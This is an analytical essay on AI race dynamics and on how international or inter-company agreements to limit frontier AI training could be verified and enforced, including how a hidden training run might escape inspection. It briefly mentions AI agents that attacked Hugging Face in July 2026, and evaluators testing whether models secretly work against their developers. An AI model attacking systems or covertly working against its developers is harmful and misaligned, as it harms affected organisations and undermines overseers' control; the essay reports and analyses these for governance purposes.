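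The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. But it has a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{or}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

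If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because the leading team can see when a rival is close. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 in capability and enmity is at its maximum. If the leader took precautions of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by taking precautions below 0.2 and still have some chance of success. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.3, where the second team could pass it only by causing a certain disaster. The leader then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that did not know how close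 the second team was might well have been more careful.

More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If skill matters much more than taking risks ($\mu=10$), the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version. If five teams know nobody's capability and $\mu=2$, halving $e$ cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. (Competition law could make the last of these difficult for companies.)

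The model gives a reason to be wary of publishing detailed comparisons of capability while nobody has promised any restraint. The teams in it can't make an agreement, so they can use what they learn only to race. Frontier developers are already in roughly this position, because they can try each other's released models and read the public test results. But the model doesn't show that AI developers should hide their progress from each other. Members of a real agreement need some information to check that the others are complying, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

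### When each side would rather hold back

The parties may be in a *stag hunt* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Suppose two developers each get 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A developer that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, because it prefers 5 to 3. But if it expects the rival to race, it will also race, because it prefers 1 to 0.

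Trust matters a great deal in this game. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$, it will hold back when

$$5p > 3p + (1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{3}.$$

If holding back alone meant losing 4 instead of getting 0, $p$ would have to exceed about 71%. Askell and colleagues use the general form of this condition to identify what helps companies cooperate. Besides trust, it helps if they gain more from joint restraint, lose less when others don't reciprocate, gain less by exploiting the others' restraint, or would suffer more if everybody raced. One measure can change several of these at once. For example, liability for accidents makes it less profitable to race alone and more costly if everybody races.

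In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't help, because a company will still cheat even if it is certain its rival won't. But as Askell and colleagues note, repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and $\delta=0.9$, suppose each member either always cheats or complies until it discovers cheating. If discovery takes one year, a member does better by complying as long as it is at least 6% confident that the other will comply too. If discovery takes four years, it needs to be about 36% confident. Slower detection therefore makes cheating more tempting and trust riskier.

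Recent models of AI competition disagree about which game best describes the leading powers' situation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which each country races even though it expects a net loss, because letting its rival win would be worse. According to the paper, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs.

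*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards AI far more capable than humans or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it less, they may be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. If they fear it too little, both race, which is most likely when neither is far ahead.

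Whether a state gains by racing depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose a state could be sure of winning by racing alone, and a safe win is worth 1. If racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe with harm $C$, it is worth $0.85 - 0.15C$, which is negative if $C$ is above about 5.7. A government that thinks a catastrophe could end its country should easily put $C$ above that, while one that expects a bad but recoverable accident might not.

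Governments act on the harm they expect, as Roussel and colleagues recognise. They cite opinion polls and open letters as evidence that people increasingly see the danger, but accept that the conditions for a pause still look limited. Polls are fairly weak evidence of what the US or Chinese leadership believes in private. The paper had also not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on such systems.

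### Two experiments with a shared loss

These models assume that the parties calculate correctly. Researchers have tested whether real people reach a joint target when everyone will suffer if the group misses it. For *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. The group had to collect €120, an average of €20 each. If it fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had left, depending on the version of the game. Students could see what the others had contributed but could not talk to each other.

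| Risk of losing the savings | Average kept if nobody contributes | Kept if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to try very hard, since reaching the target would have left them poorer on average. The results for the groups facing a 90% risk are more worrying, because their members had far more to gain by reaching the target, yet half of these groups failed, most of them narrowly. Students who gave too little early on were relying on others to make up the difference, and some who had already given their share may not have wanted to give more so that others could keep their money.

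Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let the players communicate in a limited way and varied what they knew about the danger. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten more costing €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, each student proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

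In the basic version the students knew both the target and the loss. In the others, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, the target between 100 and 200 chips, or both, after the students had contributed:

| | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Target and loss known | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Target uncertain | 0 of 10 | 77 |
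| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation held up when the students did not know how bad the loss would be, but it collapsed when they did not know how much they had to contribute to prevent it, because one chip then did little to reduce the risk. When the target is 150 and each of the others has given 15 chips, a student who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the risk of losing €15 by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student, plus the usual €0.05. The chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group of ten but only €0.20 to the student who gives it, so uncertainty about the target turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

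The students' promises were also less reliable when the target was uncertain. When they knew the target, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. The two groups that failed each had one member who gave far less than promised. Under uncertainty, the students proposed higher totals, averaging about 166 chips, but between 75% and 82% of them gave less than they had pledged.

We can't be sure the pledges caused the better results than in the 2008 experiment, because the games differed in other ways too. Barrett and Dannenberg's students made a single decision, and avoiding the loss cost them less relative to its size. Other evidence suggests that communication helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players in a similar game did better when they could express their feelings and expectations, even in culturally mixed groups.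 However, the committed free riders did not change their behaviour.

### From students to governments and companies

A student in Magdeburg risked at most €20 and answered to nobody, whereas a president has to consider voters and generals, and a chief executive has to consider investors. Some researchers have tried to imitate these pressures by making players act in teams. For example, in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 people into six "countries" of three, though three volunteers are still very different from a government.

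The experiments may make cooperation look too easy because all the players were identical. When Barrett and Dannenberg's groups needed 150 chips, 15 each was the obvious fair share, and at least half of the students gave exactly that. The United States and China have no obvious way to divide a limit on computing power. They would first have to bargain over their shares, and might fail to agree even if they knew exactly where the danger began. But the experiments may also make cooperation look too hard, because the students were anonymous and played the real game once, while governments and companies deal with each other for years and can retaliate.

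Barrett and Dannenberg think that climate negotiations resemble the uncertain groups in their experiment. In 2009 governments agreed on a limit of 2°C of warming, then pledged cuts too small to meet it. This is consistent with their view, but other factors, such as disputes over how much richer countries should pay, could also explain it. The experiment is stronger evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers assigned students to the versions at random and the difference was very large (18 of 20 groups against none).

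Most recent work on AI agreements is mathematical modelling. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) does include tests, but the players are AI models. In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or build them faster. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to build faster, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. These results would matter if ministers relied on such systems for advice, but they are weak evidence of what ministers themselves would do.

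Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. If the Magdeburg result carries over, developers that promise to stop "before it becomes dangerous" will sound ambitious but do less than they promised. More research may not solve this. Barrett told Climate Central that countries have an incentive to do too little until uncertainty about a threshold falls almost to zero. Even so, groups in such games cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

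Members can also impose a definite loss on countries that stay out or break the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members. If most of a country's trading partners had joined, it lost more by staying out than it saved by free riding, however uncertain the damage to the ozone layer was. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips to violators from a stated date, though this would have the same weaknesses as O'Keefe's plan.

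## Checking compliance and answering a breach

Members can deny chips to a violator only if they know who the violator is, and the longer they take to find out, the more it gains by cheating. An AI agreement therefore needs rules that inspectors can check, and a plan for what happens when a member fails a check.

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt it. They accept that the political will does not exist yet.

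### What members promise and declare

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Limiting the model's abilities directly would be better, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, requires inspectors' approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose bans start at points from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations.

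Within 120 days, each member would have to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would record the location, type and number of the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Before a training run above $10^{22}$ operations, the developer would submit its code, training data and an estimate of the computation.

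*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out four questions that inspectors have to answer. A state or firm that wants to cheat will look for the question that inspectors check least well.

| Question | Available now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Interviews, records and inspectors on site | Rerunning parts of the work without exposing the model |
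| Did it follow the rules? | Tests that the developer allows | Confidential tests on hardware both sides trust |
| Is a known data centre doing undeclared work? | Usage records, inspectors on site, switching chips off | Reliable sensors, network taps and secure chips |
| Are there undeclared data centres? | Satellite images, sales and power records, informers | Ways to find small sites |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers develop them much further. Until then, an agreement would have to depend heavily on human inspectors or informers.

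### Measuring what a known data centre does

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Software can often detect from these records whether the chips are training a model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their work, and that it becomes less accurate when customers split training between providers.

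A stronger check is to repeat some of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors pick a few intervals, rerun the training from one copy to the next, and compare the result with what the developer saved. They have to allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers differently each time.

This only confirms the work the developer declared. To find undeclared work, inspectors could measure the data centre's power use, estimate its total computing from that, and subtract the declared part. If their estimate were accurate only to within 10%, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000. Researchers are still studying the basic measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, records the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when training is hidden among ordinary use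 of a model.

Inspectors could also intercept the data passing between chips, or between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device for the outside link, where inspectors would only have to watch one connection instead of thousands. Or the chips could keep a signed record of what they run. That might eventually be the most precise method, but China would have to trust that an American chip designer had not built in a secret way around it.

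If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, they can insist that the operator switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort. Switching off chips would be expensive, so a member that earns a lot from AI would have good reason to help develop a better alternative.

### How long a hidden training run takes

Suppose each chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. A run of $10^{26}$ operations on $N$ chips then takes

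$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\,N}\ \text{seconds}.$$

With 10,000 chips, this is about 290 days. With 100,000, it is 29 days.

If a visit would reveal the run, inspectors who came every 90 days would catch the smaller operation with at least 200 days to spare, but they could miss the larger one entirely because its run takes only 29 days. Visits every two weeks would catch the larger operation with at least two weeks left to respond, but an operator who knew the dates could hide the evidence. If the visits came at random, once every 30 days on average, the 29-day run would still have a 38% chance of finishing unseen. To reduce this to 5%, inspectors would have to come about every ten days on average. If they came that often, they may as well stay on site permanently, as they do from the start under the draft.

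Inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about. Size matters here too, because a small site is easier to hide but takes longer to finish:

| H100 chips | Power | Visible signs | Time for $10^{26}$ operations | Time for $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a shipping container | 79 years | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
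| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers on a small building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Larger still | 29 days | 7 hours |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody has tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They rely mainly on one open study, in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but a government hiding a site would keep its cooling towers out of view. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that roughly a million of the world's approximately 20 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner.

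A limit of $10^{26}$ looks much easier to enforce than one of $10^{24}$, because a cheater with 1,000 chips would need eight years to exceed the first and a month to exceed the second.

Larger projects also involve more people who might talk. If 200 people know about a hidden site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A government that chose its staff for loyalty could reduce both figures considerably.

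### Why the estimates will not last

Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would need about $3.7\times10^{24}$ in three years, and 1,000 hidden chips could train it in three and a half months instead of eight years. After a little over four years, it would need only $10^{24}$. Faster chips would shorten the training time further. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, which would mean searching for ever smaller sites.

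Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind current language models, brought a sevenfold saving. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training. They suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the same problem. Detecting such research seems much harder than watching data centres, since a new method may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

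*Distributed training* spreads one run over several places. Ten sites of 1,000 chips could match one site of 10,000, and each small site would look like an ordinary commercial building. If coordinating the sites wasted a fifth of the computing, a run that takes 290 days at one site would take about 360. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will work with little loss, which they call a pessimistic assumption, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

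The calculation also leaves out what happens after training. Many recent models do better when they use more computation to answer a question, and a developer can improve an existing model with far less computation than it took to train. To deal with this, the draft limits further training of existing models to $10^{23}$ operations, but it has no similar limit on using them. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but they accept that inspectors would also have to monitor use if models became capable enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already trained, so a limit on training would not have stopped them once they were running.

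Some training methods also look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempted answers and learns from the good ones. Much of the computing goes into generating the answers, so inspectors may struggle to tell from power or network readings that the model is being trained.

### Who inspects, and what they may see

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles directly, whereas the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites on behalf of many states. The draft combines the two approaches by creating an international technical body and requiring written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site for any run above $10^{22}$ operations. Either inspector can refuse, which gives each country a veto it could misuse to delay the other's companies.

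The draft also has a council approve *challenge inspections*, which are visits to a suspicious site. The council initially consists of just these two countries and makes its active decisions by consensus. If that rule covers challenge inspections, either country could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so governments evidently found the right politically difficult to use.

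Inspectors with full access could steal what they were checking. *Confidential computing* is supposed to prevent this. Both sides first examine and agree on a test program. The developer then supplies its encrypted model, and the inspectors supply encrypted test questions. The hardware lets only the agreed program read the model and questions, and releases only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". A full copy of a large model could take up terabytes, so nobody can steal one through an answer that short. But an output of a few thousand characters might be enough to reveal a valuable method.

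The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues think a capable state could probably hack the existing versions. They suggest running the tests on a small set of computers that both sides have examined and guard together. Harack and colleagues propose something similar.

A register of data centres could also serve as a list of military targets, but this objection is probably manageable, because the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases, and large data centres are harder to hide than missiles. Military and intelligence data centres are a bigger problem. The draft allows less intrusive checks there, which may be the only way to get governments to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would use one of those sites.

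### Who decides that a member has cheated

The IAEA reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, and states decide what to do. This lets inspectors concentrate on the evidence, but the accused state or its allies may have a veto over the response. In a council of just the United States and China, neither country is likely to vote that it has broken the agreement. Excluding the accused country's vote, a rule known as consensus minus one, would not help, because the accuser would then decide alone. Each country would therefore have to judge the evidence for itself, and under the draft, they would make their own checks in parallel.

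Most alarms may be false. Suppose there are 500 declared data centres and one is cheating. A test detects 90% of cheats but also flags 1% of honest sites. On average, it will flag about five honest sites, so a flagged site has a 15% chance of being guilty. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy flags the same site, the chance rises to 94%. A member that imposed sanctions after the first alarm would usually be punishing an honest partner.

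Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to a suspicious site in steps. They first ask for an explanation, then examine the site more closely. If that doesn't settle the matter, they ask for access they would not normally have, such as permission to read the code. In an extreme case, they ask the member to turn off some or all of its chips while they investigate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission in 1972 for the first step, so that officials who knew the treaties could sort out misunderstandings before they became accusations.

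### Graduated penalties

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Life Itself's *Elinor Ostrom's 8 Principles for Managing a Commons* lists the features she thought successful ones had in common, including members who monitor each other and graduated sanctions for rule-breakers. In some Japanese villages, for example, guards who caught someone taking wood or grass out of season demanded cash or saké, and the village could banish people for serious offences.

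A small first penalty makes sense if the offence may have been a mistake. It tells the offender that somebody noticed, and it reassures everyone else that others aren't getting away with cheating. People also report a neighbour more readily if the neighbour won't be ruined. But a village can survive the loss of some firewood, whereas a single AI breach might decide the contest. The penalties for AI should therefore depend on the danger as well as on the number of offences:

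| Finding | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A register is late or incomplete | A deadline to correct it, then more frequent inspections at the member's expense |
| Readings do not match the declared work | A closer inspection, with more reruns and interviews |
| A member refuses access | A pause at the site until inspectors get in |
| A run has exceeded the limit | An immediate stop, control over every known copy of the model, and no new chips for a fixed period |
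| The member carries on | Sanctions, and freedom for the others to suspend their own duties |

A penalty also has to be larger when a breach is less likely to be caught. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must be more than four times what the member gained. Otherwise, members might commit many small breaches that each look like an accident. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest partial penalties even when the evidence is ambiguous.

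### Suspending the agreement and releasing the others

Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty seriously breaches it, the other can suspend or end it. If the treaty has more than two parties, the remaining parties can suspend or end it if they all agree. A single party can also suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers often give disarmament treaties as the example.

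An AI agreement would probably fall under this rule, but releasing the other members entirely is a drastic remedy. If one of five members exceeds the limit and the other four all start racing, the danger grows. The others could instead get permission only to match the breach. For example, if one member trains a model with twice the permitted computation, the others could do the same until it gives up the model. This remedy is still imperfect, because inspectors can't prove that nobody kept a secret copy.

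Members of an AI agreement would do better to answer a breach by suspending benefits first, such as chip deliveries, and to keep inspections going for as long as possible. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the verification but said it would keep to the limits, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The United States then withheld much of its own data. Both countries could still watch each other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but a satellite can't count the warheads inside a missile, let alone show what a chip is computing.

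### Leaving the agreement

Most arms treaties let a member leave legally. The terms differ a good deal:

| Treaty | Notice | Effect on the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | The limits ended for all five |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months, with reasons | They remain bound |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months, with reasons | The treaty ended, as it had only two parties |
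| New START, 2010 | Three months, with reasons | The treaty would have ended, as it had only two parties |

A state that wants to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice. It must explain which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but it decides for itself whether they have. The notice period is meant to give others time to persuade it to stay.

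North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, but suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003, after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, it announced that it was leaving and said it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty's other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and their disagreement has not affected North Korea's weapons.

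Three months' notice would give even less protection with AI. In that time, 100,000 chips could complete three runs of $10^{26}$ operations, one after another. The notice period is useful only if the limits and inspections still apply during it. Members could also require a departing state to return or disable any chips it received under the agreement. A state that has decided to race may ignore these requirements, but expelling inspectors during the notice period would at least warn everyone else.

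A much longer notice period for withdrawal, such as the two years in the Washington treaty, would give the other members more time to prepare. But governments may refuse to join if they can't leave quickly, or may break the agreement instead of withdrawing properly.

New START ended without either party withdrawing. It was due to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five more, which the parties agreed in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired, but without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had still not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Washington said it wanted a new and better treaty instead.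 The expiry left the two largest nuclear powers without binding limits on their long-range weapons.

The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this by keeping its limits in force until a replacement is ready. But the party that preferred the old terms would then have little reason to negotiate new ones, and AI limits would go out of date much faster than limits on warheads. As a compromise, the limits and inspections could continue for a year after the expiry date while the parties negotiate.

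## Agreements among competing AI developers

Treaties bind governments, but companies do most of the work that an AI agreement would restrict. Those companies could also agree on limits among themselves, perhaps faster than their governments could. A *pacing agreement* is a commitment among frontier developers to slow or pause capability work under stated conditions. By early December 2026, the leading American developers had not published one, though several of their chief executives had said they wanted to slow down. Four consumers had sued the companies, claiming that these statements already amounted to an illegal agreement.

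### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme called *coordinated pausing*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal of its kind. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
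3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

For example, a test might measure how often a model can break into a well-defended network, with a limit of 20%. Developer A's new model succeeds 30% of the time, so A stops work on it and tells the others. B has a similar model and stops too. C's best model succeeds only 5% of the time, so C carries on. If the pause lasts long enough, C will catch up and reach the limit as well.

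The third step makes it easier for developers to test honestly. If A had to pause alone, B could take its customers, so A would be tempted to hide the result. But each developer also has to pause for the others' false alarms. Suppose five developers with similar models each run four tests a year, and a test wrongly fails a safe model 2% of the time. A developer that pauses only for its own tests has about an 8% chance of a needless pause in a year. If it pauses for everybody's tests, the chance is about 33%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each failure before anyone pauses would reduce this to below 1%.

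Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. Felstead, a researcher on competition law and AI, assessed how risky they would be under US antitrust law:

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each developer decides alone |
| Formal agreement | It has promised the other developers | High |
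| Common auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Lower than for a formal agreement, but still real |
| Legal duty | The law requires it | Little or none |

Voluntary agreements among AI developers have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would pause too.

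### What the developers said in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. In June, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. The essay argued that a company pausing alone would only change who was in the lead. But Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

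Anthropic wanted a pause to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries, all stopping under the same conditions. The essay also said that a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but Anthropic did not supply them. Its wording, "we expect that we would", is closer to a prediction than a promise.

Conditional offers also leave open who goes first. If two developers each promise to pause when the other does, they keep their promises whether both pause or neither does. They need something that starts both pauses at once, such as a date or a failed test.

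The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask them to stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

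Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Holland & Knight notes that he compared the evaluators to the officials who supervise large banks from inside the banks' offices.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. One possible rule would require a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. The companies might also limit the computing power used for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments (a later section covers agreements between rival states). Amodei added that a slowdown must not let China overtake the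 United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

The other companies' leaders replied quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the proposal, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more sceptical. He implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

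These replies committed the companies to much less than Amodei had proposed. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would help against misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI was using internally.

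Altman made a specific commitment only on the first step. On the second, he said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Their work could range from comparing test results to planning a slowdown, and the companies have not published any shared limit.

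In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily to meet them. He evidently did not want to rely only on an agreement between companies. He defends Anthropic's strategy by arguing that a careful company can push its competitors to adopt better practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also makes its rivals race harder, because it builds some of the most capable models itself. Both effects are plausible, but what recruits say is weak evidence for the first, because they may want to please their new employer.

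### What the outside evaluators can do

In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members. They have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

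OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilot projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations. The table compares their work with that of two evaluators at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Some information stays off limits |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | It needs approval to publish |
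| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months, with free access only to approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

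Several safety researchers said that this fell well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

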